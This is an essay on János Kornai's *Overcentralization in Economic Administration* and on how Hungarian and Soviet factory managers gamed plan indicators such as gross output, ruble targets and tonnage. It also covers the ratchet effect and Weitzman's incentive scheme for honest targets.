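# Kornai's Overcentralization in Economic Administration and the gaming of plan indicators

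## What Kornai studied and how

*Overcentralization in Economic Administration* is a study of central planning by the Hungarian economist János Kornai. He wrote it as a dissertation in 1955 and 1956 and published it in Budapest in 1957, with an English translation following in 1959. It examines Hungarian light industry, which makes cloth, clothing, shoes and similar goods, and draws mainly on conversations with the managers and officials who ran it. Kornai found that they concentrated on the figures their superiors judged them by, often at the expense of the purpose those figures were meant to serve.

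### How a ministry ran a factory

In a Soviet-type economy, the state owned the factories and ran them through a hierarchy. A national planning office worked out targets for the country. Below it were the ministries, each in charge of a branch of industry, and below them the enterprises. An enterprise, such as a textile mill or a shoe factory, had its own manager and accounts but little freedom to choose what to make. The authorities set prices, which could stay the same for years whether goods were scarce or in surplus. Kornai called the tie between a ministry and an enterprise a vertical link, and the tie between two enterprises, as buyer and seller, a horizontal link. In Hungary the vertical links dominated, so a manager's fortunes depended far more on the ministry than on customers.

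The ministry gave enterprises their orders through yearly plans. In *Over-centralization of Economic Management*, a short English summary of the study, Kornai (1957) reports that the ministry's industrial departments drew up these plans with almost no input from each enterprise's manager, chief engineer or head of planning. The departments made few detailed calculations of what the country needed, yet their orders could be very detailed. Kornai recalled in *Centralization and the Capitalist Market Economy* (2012) that managers spoke with scorn of directives that fixed the next year's weaving in square metres for each fabric and width. The managers asked where anyone got such exact numbers when production and sales were so uncertain.

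Gregory (2019), in *Kornai's Overcentralization and naïve empiricism*, writes that Kornai found that comprehensive planning hardly existed and that the working system consisted of quarterly orders for gross output, which managers could easily manipulate.

A plan indicator was a number in the plan that the ministry used to judge an enterprise, such as output value, metres of cloth or cost. Managers who fulfilled the plan received a premium, a bonus on top of their salary. The premium made some indicators much more important than others, so it mattered a good deal which numbers the ministry chose and how it defined them.

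Gross output, or production value, is the value at set prices of everything an enterprise makes, including the materials it bought from others. Value added is gross output minus those bought materials and services, and so measures what the enterprise itself contributes. Suppose a clothing factory sews 1,000 coats with a set price of 500 forints each, and spends 350,000 forints on cloth, thread and power:

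- gross output = 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 forints
- value added = 500,000 − 350,000 = 150,000 forints

Seven-tenths of the clothing factory's gross output is work done elsewhere. The factory includes the cloth in its gross output, although the weaving mill has already counted it in its own.

### A journalist in a new institute

Kornai was born in Budapest in 1928. Before he studied economic administration, he ran the economics section of *Szabad Nép*, the daily paper of the ruling Communist party, in his early twenties. According to *New Course Economics* (Péteri 1997), a history of Hungarian economic research in these years, in that post he sat in on the party's highest committee for economic policy, where he could read the confidential papers but could not speak. He had no degree in any subject.

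Kornai lost faith in the system for moral reasons before he lost it for economic ones. In 1954 Sándor Haraszti, a veteran Communist editor just out of prison, told him that the security police had tortured him there. Kornai joined the journalists at the paper who were rebelling against the Stalinist leadership, and in April 1955 the leadership removed them. *Winning a Gamble with Communism*, Skidelsky's review of Kornai's memoirs, describes how the party first made them confess to mistakes. That June Kornai took a junior post at the Institute of Economics of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and began his dissertation almost immediately.

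A few years earlier, no state institute could have sent a researcher into factories to look for faults. Economists under Stalinism mostly explained quotations from Marx, Lenin and Stalin, and used them to justify decisions the party had already made. The government kept most economic statistics secret. After Stalin died in March 1953, the Hungarian leadership admitted that it had mismanaged the country for years. According to Péteri, an important part of the leadership came to believe that the system could not survive without reliable information.

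The Politburo approved the new Institute in November 1954, and it opened in January 1955 under István Friss. Friss had been the party's second man in economic policy for six years and had supervised Kornai's newspaper work in that role. He lost the position because he opposed the reforms of the prime minister, Imre Nagy. He had also seen policy fail for lack of facts. The Institute's founding plan committed its staff to studying concrete events and drawing theory from them afterwards. They studied what they called partial problems, questions with clear limits of time, place and institution, and planning in one branch of industry fitted that description well. Péteri argues that in return for this freedom, economists had to stay useful to policymakers and avoid "bourgeois" theory.

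### Interviews, working teams and field notes

Kornai wanted to describe how the planned economy actually worked, which he thought nobody in Hungary had attempted. In the first preface, he complained that the dozens of textbooks on planning all described how the economy would work if it worked as their authors wished.

The Institute explained in its report for 1955 that researchers would observe planning directly, both in enterprises and in the authorities above them, up to the national planning office, and would form working teams of specialists from both levels. These teams were in effect panels of informants, made up of managers and ministry officials who met the researchers repeatedly and explained how things worked in practice. Kornai recorded much of what he heard in these discussions and in interviews as field notes, and compared the informants' accounts. Péteri likens this to the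 fieldwork of an anthropologist who tries to see a culture as its members see it.

Kornai wrote that he compared elementary statistics, individual cases and the answers of people who took part in the events. He described this method in the preface to the second Hungarian edition, which the *New Hungarian Quarterly* (1990) printed in English as "My Days as a Naive Reformer". His model, so far as he had one, was the Hungarian village research of the 1930s, whose writers documented rural life at first hand in the hope of reform.

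Kornai knew almost no economic theory apart from Marxism. He did not know about the debate between Ludwig von Mises, Oskar Lange and Friedrich Hayek over whether socialist planning could work at all, or that Western scholars were already studying the Soviet economy. He left Marxist theory out because the labour theory of value did not help him describe a factory. He estimated that about 95 per cent of the text is description and the rest is recommendations for change. He later suspected that his ignorance had helped him, because he might not have dared to write the pages on vertical and horizontal links if he had known what economists mean by a model.

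The method was also partly a necessity. Péteri judges that before 1955 or 1956 standard statistics were so scarce that a researcher could hardly have tested a hypothesis on them. The Institute was better placed than most because it had the right to hold secret documents, which it kept in office safes. But these papers, which circulated among policymakers, were a poor substitute for a consistent series of data on enterprises.

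This kind of evidence is good for showing how a rule operates. A manager can explain which indicator the premium depends on, what the factory did in the last weeks of the quarter to reach the target, and how the ministry responded. An official can confirm or dispute that account, and has different reasons for distorting it. When both describe the same rule and the same reaction, we can be fairly confident that the rule worked that way. Managers were also often describing conduct that reflected poorly on them, which makes their accounts more believable. But they could blame the ministry's rules, so they had some motive to exaggerate how tightly the rules bound them.

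Kornai's evidence on the scale of these practices is weak. He used none of the survey methods that Western researchers had by then developed, so his cases do not show what share of factories behaved in a given way, or how much cloth, labour or money each practice wasted. He also states in the 1957 summary that he deliberately set out to show the system's contradictions and failings and did not try to weigh them against its results. A practice that fills several pages may therefore have been rare, or common but caused little waste. Kornai thought that many of the phenomena also occurred outside light industry. His judgement deserves some weight because he had read the confidential papers for years, but examples from light industry cannot test it.

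David Granick, an American specialist on Soviet industry, pointed out another limit when he reviewed the English edition. He called the approach basically a fact-finding one and said Kornai's view of the problems was "that of the administrators with whom he talked", whereas most academic Marxists would have taken a different view. Péteri, who quotes the remark, considers it an acute observation about method. It is also at least partly praise, since administrators knew the rules and the ways round them better than professors did. But they were less well placed to know what it was like to use the goods. Péteri mentions managers and ministry officials in the working teams, but no shoppers or shop-floor workers. The book is therefore likely to be more reliable on how factories manipulated their figures than on how much the public lost as a result.

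### Defence, attack and later editions

Kornai defended the dissertation on 24 September 1956. Vahabi (2019), in *Socialism and Kornai’s revolutionary perspective*, reports that the defence became a public event with several hundred people present. György Péter, the head of the Central Statistical Bureau and an early advocate of reform, chaired it. He told the audience that the dissertation reminded him of how physics became a true science when Galileo stopped speculating and took up the yardstick, the clock and the weight. The comparison was somewhat generous, because Kornai had relied more on observation than on measurement.

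Revolution broke out on 23 October, and Soviet troops moved in to crush it on 4 November. The book came out in 1957, but by then the new government of János Kádár was restoring party control, and party writers had begun a campaign against "revisionism", their word for departures from orthodox Marxism. Friss, who was still Kornai's director and once again the party's head of economic policy, discussed the book in a lecture on 20 September 1957, and the party daily printed a condensed version on 2 October. Friss granted that Kornai had generally been careful to draw only conclusions that his material supported. But he objected to Kornai's call to change the "economic mechanism", which Kornai had defined so broadly that it included the whole machinery of economic activity. Friss argued that this could be read as a rejection of the socialist system, and that if Kornai meant that, he was openly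 rejecting Marxism.

Péteri argues in *Purge and Patronage* (2002) that Friss used the lecture to shield the Institute and its way of doing research, and that he phrased his remarks conditionally so that Kornai could still clear himself. Most historians have instead treated the lecture as the moment when the conservative line won. Kádár's reaction supports Péteri's general point, because three weeks later he rebuked Friss for being too gentle. However, Kádár meant too gentle towards György Péter and another economist, Tamás Nagy. Kornai was the one researcher on whom Friss gave ground. He was in the audience and was terrified, because the regime was hanging people for political crimes at the time.

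In February 1958 the party opened an investigation of the Institute. Two of the investigators blamed the "political distortions" in Kornai's book on the habit of studying partial problems empirically. To make peace, Kornai conceded that some of his language had been faulty, which Skidelsky reports he found degrading, but he still lost his post in September 1958. In the passage on the book that Péteri reproduces, Friss objects to the call for reform but disputes none of the findings about factories and ministries. He had run economic policy under the system Kornai described, so he was well placed to notice errors.

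Oxford University Press published John Knapp's English translation in 1959. The publisher's description of the 1994 reissue calls it the first book by an East European published in the West to openly criticize socialist central planning. Kornai reread the text after more than thirty years for the 1990 Hungarian edition, and still considered it a correct report on the system as it stood before the reforms. Its proposed remedies held up less well. In 1956 he had believed that better prices and incentives could make state-owned industry work, and neither he nor the people he interviewed had thought to question state ownership itself.

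## How the output target changed what factories made

Top managers in Hungarian light industry earned premiums by fulfilling a quarterly plan, which the ministry set in money terms. Tom Kemp, a British Marxist, reviewed the English edition of Kornai's book in *Stalinist Planning* (1960). According to his summary of the findings, the premium governed the whole rhythm of production in a plant, and managers who knew how to benefit made a fetish of fulfilling the plan.

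If a manager sees a few weeks before the quarter ends that the factory will miss its target, the factory can try to make more goods, but its machines, workers and hours are limited. It can also make more expensive goods. Gross output includes the value of bought materials, so a coat in expensive wool adds more to the total than a coat in cheap wool, even if both take the same work to sew. Kemp reports that factories might turn to more expensive articles to inflate the figure in this way.

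Kemp also describes a great spurt towards the end of each quarter to get past 100 per cent, after which the plant returned to its routine pace. Managers have good reason to work this way when their premium depends on reaching 100 per cent. A shortfall in the fourth week doesn't reduce the premium if they can make it up by the thirteenth, and the count restarts at zero each quarter. Finishing everything possible by the deadline also leaves little half-made work to complete in the next quarter, which probably lengthened the lull. Managers who far exceeded the target risked a higher one next time, which is known as the ratchet effect.

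Managers gave less attention to whatever did not count towards their premium. Gregory, in *Kornai's Overcentralization and naïve empiricism*, writes that factories had to fulfil their output orders at any price. A manager under such orders has little reason to save material or to ask whether shoppers want a more expensive coat. Kemp concludes that the system was inefficient and bad at giving consumers the right kinds of goods.

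Kornai thought managers were bound to react like this under the conditions he described, against the will of a centre that was supposed to be all-powerful. In the third chapter he set out seven regularities in their behaviour, and in his Hungarian Quarterly preface he named four of them: plan bargaining, plan speculation, the last-minute rush and the treatment of the plan as a fetish. Switching to more expensive goods is presumably an example of plan speculation, while plan bargaining seems to mean haggling with the ministry over the target. Kornai offered his list as the real laws of socialism, in contrast to the standard textbook of the time, which taught that ever-rising consumption was such a "law".

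Kornai's documented case concerns output value. He also remembered ministry orders in square metres of cloth, but he gave them as an example of absurd detail and did not say that weavers manipulated them. *The lonely giant* (Csaba, 2023), a survey of Kornai's work, mentions targets in tons only as something that other people at the time blamed for waste. Neither Kemp nor the 1990 preface gives the premium rate, so it is hard to tell how much a manager would lose by ending a quarter at 99 per cent of the target.

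### An invented mill

This invented example shows how far a manager could raise the gross output figure without producing anything extra. A mill can weave 400,000 metres of cloth in a quarter. Plain cloth has a set price of 20 forints a metre, of which 12 is material, and costly cloth has a set price of 50 forints, of which 42 is material. The mill contributes 8 forints a metre either way. The ministry sets a target of 9.2 million forints of gross output.

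If the mill weaves only plain cloth, its gross output is 400,000 × 20 = 8.0 million forints, which is 87 per cent of the target and 1.2 million short. Each metre the manager switches from plain to costly cloth adds 50 − 20 = 30 forints to gross output, so the manager has to switch 1,200,000 ÷ 30 = 40,000 metres to meet the target.

| | All plain cloth | 40,000 metres switched |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloth (metres) | 400,000 | 360,000 |
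| Costly cloth (metres) | 0 | 40,000 |
| Gross output (forints) | 8.0 million | 9.2 million |
| Material (forints) | 4.8 million | 6.0 million |
| Value added (forints) | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |
| Share of target | 87% | 100% |

On paper the mill's output has risen by 15 per cent, but it has woven the same number of metres and added the same value. The whole increase is the cost of material it bought. If the premium depends strictly on reaching 100 per cent, switching 39,000 metres would bring the mill to 99.7 per cent and earn the manager nothing, while switching more than 40,000 would bring no further reward.

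The manager switches to the costlier cloth to close the gap in the plan, and would do so even if nobody wanted it. The extra 1.2 million forints of material may not be wasted, since people may have wanted better cloth and would gladly have paid for it. Even if they didn't want it, the manager could probably still sell it in a shortage, because shops with empty shelves take what they can get.

### Kornai's diagnosis and remedies

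Kornai blamed the rules more than the people who worked under them. He credited Marxism with teaching him that when a fault is widespread and lasting, a researcher should look for its cause in the system before blaming mistakes or personalities. According to Kemp, the faults Kornai identified were specific and removable: the centre relied too much on instructions, the authorities were unrealistic, and policy changed too often. Kornai also wrote that in many fields the leadership had replaced persuasion with bullying.

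Kornai wanted enterprises to have fewer instructions and more freedom. Much of his programme came from György Péter, head of the statistical office, who had argued for prices that balance supply and demand and for rewarding managers mainly by profit. Kemp lists further proposals, including broader material incentives for managers, fewer changes of top management, profit-sharing for workers and larger differences in pay.

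Kornai added that these changes depend on each other. He warned that a profit incentive might achieve little, or even do harm, if prices stayed as they were. Suppose that, for the invented mill, the ministry drops the output target and pays the premium on profit, and the price office has set costly cloth at 55 forints a metre instead of 50. Costly cloth now leaves the mill 13 forints a metre after materials, against 8 for plain. If weaving costs are the same for both, the manager will make as much costly cloth as possible. As long as cloth of every kind is scarce, shops will take it, and the official price will stay at 55. A mistake in the price list, rather than the output target, will then determine what the mill makes.

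With free prices and enough cloth in the shops, customers who preferred plain cloth could buy it, and the price of costly cloth would fall. If it fell to 48 forints a metre, the mill would make only 6 forints' profit on each metre, and the manager would go back to making plain cloth. So the profit incentive works only if prices respond to buyers, which requires an end to chronic shortage. Kornai linked the shortages to forced growth, the leadership's policy of expanding industry as fast as it could, and concluded that growth policy had to change too.

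When Kornai's colleagues at the Institute of Economics discussed the manuscript, some were irritated that he found fault with every possible change, and they asked whether anything would please him. The question was fair, since his text was nearly all description.

Kornai was less clear about how fast reform should go. In the 1990 preface he recalled proposing that the whole mechanism change "radically, and at one stroke". But Vahabi, in *Socialism and Kornai’s revolutionary perspective*, quotes a passage from the book in which Kornai asks for harmonious reform of plan indicators, incentives, prices, money and credit. Kornai adds that the reform need not happen in every sphere at once, since that would probably cause too much upheaval. The passage from the 1950s is better evidence of what he thought then than a recollection more than thirty years later, so he was apparently willing to phase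 in the changes.

### Power and knowledge

Kemp accepted Kornai's description of the factories but rejected his remedies. He thought the essential problem was that bullies held power to begin with, rather than centralization, and that the social position of the people giving orders mattered more than how many they gave. He predicted that Kornai's proposals would make no substantial difference while János Kádár and the same top managers stayed in charge, and compared the proposals to the advice of a writer on business administration in a capitalist country. He thought workers would have to establish factory democracy themselves.

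Kemp's objection explains little about what the mill weaves. Suppose the workers elected both the minister and the manager, but everyone at the mill still shared a premium for reaching 9.2 million forints. They would all still gain from switching the 40,000 metres. The objection explains much better why such a rule could last for years, since the people who wore the cloth could not remove the officials responsible for the rule.

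Kemp suspected that Kornai had stopped short out of caution, because going further would have meant siding with the revolution, and then no Hungarian publisher would have printed the book. Kornai later wrote that he had not censored himself, but had failed to see how much ownership and political power mattered. He came to agree with Kemp about where the book fell short, but drew a very different lesson. Kemp wanted workers to control state industry, whereas Kornai came to regard the growth of private business as the most important part of Hungary's reforms.

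Boettke and Candela raise a different objection in *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism*. They direct attention to what people can know when they make decisions without a market, and argue that badly aligned incentives are not the fundamental cause of socialist economies' failures. Their main subject is Kornai's later work on shortages, but the argument, which goes back to Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, also applies to the factories of 1956. As Leeson sets it out in *We're All Austrians Now*, nobody trades factories and materials without private ownership, so they have no market prices, and without those prices nobody can work out which use of them is worth most. Hayek added that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people and that prices bring it together.

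Even a manager who earned no premium and wanted only to serve the public would have to guess whether the mill should weave the 40,000 metres of costly cloth, and the ministry would know even less. The right choice depends on whether buyers value the better cloth enough to justify another 30 forints of material per metre. The manager cannot tell this from the prices of the cloth and the material, because an office sets both.

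This is a serious gap in any remedy that changes only the premium. It also explains why the ministry could not just have ordered the right mix of cloth. But ignorance does not explain why work sped up at the end of the quarter, as the deadline for the premium approached. Managers presumably knew as much about their customers in the second week as in the thirteenth. Boettke and Candela also consider motives, since they describe shortages as a way for those who control state resources to make money from that control. Kornai's call for prices that balance supply and demand already partly answered the objection, although he had not read the debate it came from.

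### The reform of 1968

Hungary eventually tried much of what Kornai had proposed. Csikós-Nagy, in *A gazdaságirányítási reform küszöbén* ("On the threshold of the reform of economic management"), recounts that the party's Central Committee decided in December 1964 to review the practice of dividing the national plan into indicators for each enterprise. The economy had constant imbalances, and growth had slowed. When the reform took effect on 1 January 1968, the authorities stopped giving enterprises compulsory orders about what to produce and almost entirely stopped rationing materials by quota. They still set some prices but left many more to buyers and sellers.

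In *The Dilemmas of a Socialist Economy*, a lecture for a research institute in Dublin, Kornai (1979) reported that production had grown by 5 to 6 per cent a year in the ten years after the targets were abolished. Real wages had risen regularly, supplies to consumers had noticeably improved, and shops offered a wider variety of goods. The wider variety is most relevant to his earlier findings, because one would expect it once factories could pay more attention to buyers than to a production figure. These improvements can't be attributed to abolishing the targets alone, since prices, credit and investment rules changed on the same day, and officials later reversed some of the measures.

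Most of the lecture is about what went wrong. The reformers had made profit the main incentive, but in the long run the state taxed and redistributed almost two-thirds of enterprises' gross profit. Practically no enterprise went bankrupt in ten years, even after world prices rose sharply in the 1970s. Kornai called the result a soft budget constraint, meaning that an enterprise could spend more than it earned because it expected the state to cover the loss.

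He explained how this happened with two imaginary firms, G and H. Firm G earns more than firm H, but perhaps only because it inherited better machines or because the price office gave its products a wider margin. The people at H feel they are being punished for something they did not do, and ask the authorities to even things out. The authorities often agree, since they believe in equal pay for equal work. When H gets into difficulty, it can change what it makes or send a delegation to the capital to plead for a subsidy, a tax allowance or an easy loan. Pleading was often the better use of a manager's time, and managers who no longer had to negotiate over output targets negotiated over money instead.

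Kemp's prediction was therefore about half right. Kádár was still in power in 1968, yet the change in the rules made a real difference to what people could buy. But the authorities kept the power to take profits and rescue enterprises that lost money, and enterprises went back to depending on the authorities, almost voluntarily, as Kornai put it. The story of the two firms could also support Boettke and Candela's view. As long as officials still set some prices, nobody could be sure whether a loss came from bad management or a bad price, which made a rescue hard to refuse.

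Kornai added another explanation in 1990. The reformers had let enterprises decide on current production but left most of the important investment decisions to the centre. He admitted that he had been wrong on this question in the book. An enterprise has little autonomy if it cannot decide whether to expand, close a line or enter a new market.

### Did Kornai expect reform to fail?

Economists disagree about how much of this Kornai had seen in 1956. Gregory thinks the book's most important finding is that partial measures could not reform the planned economy, and adds that the socialist world largely overlooked it. The publisher's description of the 1994 edition also presents the book as a case for radical change. Csaba goes further and takes its main message to be that nobody could improve the system. On his reading, the results followed inevitably from the way the system's parts worked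 together, and Kornai's description shows that poor planning and bad incentives were not to blame.

Vahabi agrees that this became the main message of Kornai's life's work, but does not think Kornai believed it yet when he wrote the dissertation. Citing the passage on gradual, harmonious reform, he considers Kornai to have been a naive reformer in 1956. This was Kornai's own term for economists who proposed to bring markets into a socialist economy without asking who owned the factories or who held political power. In 1990, Kornai himself called the book the last one he wrote as a naive reformer.

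By the time of his dissertation, Kornai was looking for systemic causes of the economy's troubles. Leeson quotes a line from Kornai's memoirs in which he says he never for a moment thought the troubles came from the system itself, but Kornai was writing there about his last years at the newspaper, before he began his research. In *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say*, Kornai (2012) credits *Economics of Shortage* (1980) with helping readers to see that half-hearted reforms would not be enough and that the system itself had to change.

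Much of the disagreement comes from the word "partial". A partial reform can mean replacing output targets while leaving prices alone, which Kornai argued in 1956 would fail. It can also mean changing targets, prices and credit together while the state still owns the factories, and he was recommending that at the time. Gregory's reading is right if it means the first kind. Csaba's is hard to reconcile with a book that proposed a programme of repairs, and fits what Kornai believed by 1980 much better.

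## Plan gaming in other studies, and the search for better targets

While Kornai was questioning managers in Budapest, a few Western economists were trying to find out how Soviet factories worked without being able to visit them. Under Stalin, hardly any foreigners except diplomats and journalists could live in the Soviet Union, and censors checked everything published there.

### Soviet factories from the outside

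David Granick, who later reviewed Kornai's book, published *Management of the Industrial Firm in the USSR* (1954), a study of heavy industry with two chapters on how the authorities measured a plant's success. His main sources were Soviet industrial newspapers and trade magazines. In *The Red Executive* (1961), he recalled that the management he read about there was very different from that described in Soviet textbooks, and that he had assumed it was peculiar to the Soviet system. People who knew American business then told him that American managers got round the rules in much the same ways.

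The press printed such things even though it was censored. Berliner, in *The Contribution of the Soviet Archives*, traces the practice to Lenin, who feared that managers and workers with secure jobs would take life easy and wanted newspapers to expose them. An engineer might write in to complain that the director had raised output by skipping stages of production, which lowered quality.

In *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner drew on interviews with Soviet citizens whom the war had stranded in Western Europe, including army deserters and people the Germans had taken for forced labour. The interviewees described managers who hoarded workers, materials and machine capacity, and rushed to meet the target at the end of each plan period. These managers preferred goods that were easy to make to goods that customers needed, and they sent out agents with personal connections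 to find supplies.

The British economist Alec Nove (1958), in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*, drew on published Soviet discussion to argue that the indicators themselves misled managers. A factory with a target in tonnes gains by making heavy goods and loses by saving material. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because the authorities counted their output by weight. A transport enterprise with a target in tonne-kilometres (weight times distance) gains by carrying heavy goods a long way. It scores 3,000 for bringing ten tonnes of bricks from a works 300 kilometres away, but only 500 for bringing them from a works 50 kilometres away. The authorities could hardly specify every chandelier and journey instead, because they lacked the scattered knowledge of customers' needs that Hayek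 had written about.

Kornai's informants had some advantages over the press and the émigrés. Berliner's émigrés were remembering factories they had left during the war, and many had reason to dislike the regime. The managers and officials Kornai met were still in their posts, so he could go back to them with someone else's account. He also heard the ministry's side. Berliner writes that until the Soviet archives opened in the 1990s, Western scholars knew the ministries mostly through what enterprises reported about dealing with them.

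Gregory, in *Kornai's Overcentralization and naïve empiricism*, finds that the American researchers used methods similar to Kornai's and reached similar conclusions. The methods were only loosely similar, since none of the Americans could interview a serving minister's staff. The agreement is more convincing because newspapers, émigrés and serving officials are likely to mislead in different ways, and because Kornai did not know that the Western studies existed.

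The archives later confirmed the general picture. Party inspectors had found managers falsifying reports and paying bribes, much as Berliner's émigrés had described. In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of this archival research, Gregory and Harrison (2005) credit Granick and Berliner with uncovering "massive principal–agent problems". Such problems arise when people who carry out orders have their own aims and know things that their superiors do not.

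### Prices for goods that did not exist in 1926

The archives also hold evidence on a kind of indicator gaming that Kornai did not describe. Soviet planners had to add up tractors, shoes and lathes, so they set most targets in rubles. At current prices, an enterprise could have met its target just by charging more. Planners therefore valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" from the start of the first five-year plan in 1928 until 1950. In *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, Harrison (1998) went through the files of the Soviet planning commission and statistical office to see how well this worked.

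New products caused the trouble. A machine first made in 1933 had no 1926/27 price, and at first the rules let the enterprise set one, using either the price at the start of mass production or the average over the first three months. Early batches are expensive because the factory is still learning and spreads its overheads over few units. Costs then fell while the "unchanged" price stayed the same, so the enterprise could meet its ruble target with less work by making more of the new machine.

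A Soviet document of 1934 put the "unchanged" prices of metal goods in general at about one and a half times American prices for 1926/27. For new products, they were at least four to five times the price of imports, and for some mining machinery twelve times.

In 1935 the planners tried to close the gap. An enterprise now had to take a new product's current price and scale it down to 1926/27, using the change in price of a similar existing product. But the enterprise could choose the similar product. Suppose a new machine costs 1,000 rubles in 1935 (the figures are invented):

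- The enterprise compares it with a machine it has made since 1926, whose price has risen from 100 to 300 rubles. The new machine gets a plan price of 1,000 ÷ 3 = 333 rubles.
- The enterprise compares it with a machine it introduced in 1934, which has an "unchanged" price of 280 rubles and now costs 300. The new machine gets a plan price of 1,000 × 280 ÷ 300 = 933 rubles.

With the second comparison, each machine counts 2.8 times as much towards the target, and the enterprise has followed the rule.

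When the planners revised the price lists, they normally allowed a ministry's total output to change by no more than 1 per cent, because a bigger change would have contradicted growth figures they had already published. If they wanted to cut the inflated price of one group of goods, they had to raise the price of another. They also had too few staff for the number of prices they had to approve, which was more than 39,000 for 1934 alone.

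Harrison does not regard the system as a complete failure. The authorities kept the prices of old products fairly steady, so enterprises had to bring out a product that was new, or looked new, before they could raise their figures. That took time and money. Later writers described "simulated innovation", in which a factory relaunched an old product with trivial changes, but Harrison found no direct evidence of it before 1950.

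For later decades, Harrison and Kim (2006), in *Plans, Prices, and Corruption*, compare official Soviet growth rates with estimates by the CIA, the American intelligence agency, which tried to strip out hidden price rises. Some of their figures, in per cent a year for 1951 to 1987, are:

| Branch | Official growth | CIA estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Chemicals | 10.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
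| Light industry | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Fuels | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

The gap is widest where products are complicated and change often, because a factory can pass off this year's lathe as a new model far more easily than a mine can pass off its coal as a new product. Harrison and Kim treat the whole gap as hidden inflation, although some of it may come from other faults in the official figures. The gap was modest in Soviet light industry, so passing off old products as new probably mattered less in the branch Kornai studied in Hungary than in engineering.

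### A plan fulfilled in rubles

Soviet planners also set many targets in physical units, and they published enough of them for 1977 to allow a comparison. According to the CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980), the value of industrial output grew by 5.7 per cent that year, just above the planned 5.6 per cent. All but two of the industrial ministries fulfilled their plans, yet more than two-thirds of individual commodities with reported output fell short of their targets.

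Managers may have manipulated the value figures, but there are other possible explanations for this. For example, if two-thirds of products, by value, miss their targets by 1 per cent and the remaining third exceed theirs by 3 per cent, total output is about 0.3 per cent above plan without any manipulation. The published commodities may also have done worse than the unpublished ones, though the CIA thought the opposite more likely because the Soviet authorities often left out bad results.

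Another possibility is that goods got better. A value figure may reflect an increase in the power of this year's machines, which a count of machines leaves out. The CIA accepted that its physical figures could understate growth for this reason.

Double-counting could also have raised the value figure, without any manager intending it. Soviet builders had once received most of their cement directly. When the leadership decided that factories should first turn it into concrete walls and other parts, statisticians counted the same cement in the output of both the cement plants and the factories making the parts. The effect may be small. The CIA cites a study of Western economies in which measuring growth by gross output instead of value added raised the growth rate by only 0.1 percentage points a year on average, though the CIA expected a larger effect in the Soviet Union.

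The agency concluded that disguised price rises were the main cause, but it could not separate their effect from that of the other causes. Its most telling evidence comes from the five-year plan for 1971 to 1975. The machinery branch officially met its goals, but in a sample of 20 types of machinery only two reached their targets, both measured in rubles. Two items are very few to go on, but the result is what we would expect if ruble targets were easier to reach on paper than targets in units.

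All of this relies on Soviet statistics for physical output, which officials could have falsified as well. Berliner gives a reason to trust them up to a point. In 1941 the German army captured a secret copy of that year's economic plan, and when Western scholars saw it after the war, its figures were almost identical to those the planning chief had announced in public. Officials more often hid a bad figure or changed its definition than falsified it. An analyst once noticed that spending on housing had fallen while the amount of new housing had risen. Officials had started to count hallways and stairwells, which added about 30 per cent to the floor space.

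### The ratchet effect

Managers could also game a target before the year began, by persuading the planners to set it low. The ratchet effect gave them a reason to work below capacity. Suppose a factory with a target of 100 could make 110. If it does, the manager collects a bonus for the extra 10, but the planners may set next year's target at 110, when the same effort would earn only the ordinary premium. The manager may therefore prefer to stop at 101 or 102.

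The usual account of Soviet industry assumed that managers held back in this way. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (1987), Bain, Miller and colleagues, including Michael Keren, modelled a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. They showed that the manager produces below capacity only under certain conditions, and that planners can use the ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast their average capacity is growing.

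The usual account is too simple, because a manager who expects to move to another post next year has little reason to protect the factory from a higher target. A manager who held back too conspicuously also risked disbelief and then a much harsher punishment than losing a bonus, as Harrison notes. So the ratchet gives managers a motive to hold back, but we need evidence from factories to know how often they did.

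### A bonus for an honest target

In 1971 the Soviet authorities began to introduce a bonus scheme designed to make managers ask for realistic targets. In 1976 the American economist Martin Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, set out the mathematics. The planners first give the enterprise a provisional target p and a bonus for meeting it. The manager then names a target t, which can be higher or lower than p. At the end of the year the enterprise has produced y, and its bonus changes as follows:

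- if y is at least t, by β(t − p) + α(y − t)
- if y is less than t, by β(t − p) − γ(t − y)

The three rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. A unit that the manager promised in advance therefore earns more than a surprise unit, and a missing unit costs more than a promised one earns. Suppose that p is 100, the manager knows the factory will make 110, and the rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6:

| Target named | Change for the target | Change for the result | Total |
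|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 2 |
| 110 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 120 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | −0.6 × 10 = −6 | 2 |

The manager does best by telling the truth. Raising the named target by one unit gains 0.4, but it loses 0.2 if the target is below 110 and 0.6 if it is above.

Managers are rarely certain of their output, and Weitzman worked out what happens then. Raising the target by a unit always gains β. It costs α if output turns out above the target, which has probability P, and γ if it turns out below. The manager stops where β = αP + γ(1 − P), which gives

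P = (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α)

With the rates above, P is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5, so the manager names a target the factory has an even chance of meeting. The planners may want a safer target for steel, because many other factories are waiting for it. If they raise γ to 1.0, the manager will name a target the factory has a three-in-four chance of meeting.

The ratchet spoils this once the planners use past results to set new targets. Suppose they set each year's provisional target at the previous year's output, and the factory can always make 110. If the manager names and makes 110 this year instead of 100, the factory earns 4 more now. Next year p is 110 instead of 100, and the factory earns 4 less. Over the two years the factory gains nothing from the extra 10 units, so the manager has no reason to make the effort. The factory can name and make 100, and its forecast will be accurate even though it could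 have made 110.

Weitzman left such calculations out of his formal model but acknowledged the problem. He thought the reform made it much less acute, because the planners meant to fix the provisional targets and the rates for five years at a time. That protects the manager in the early years of a plan, but in the last year the danger is greater than before. If the planners base the whole next plan on that year's output, an extra 10 units earn 4 once and then cost 4 in each of the following five years. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's paper, Snowberger (1977) began to analyse how enterprises would respond when planners adjusted targets in this way.

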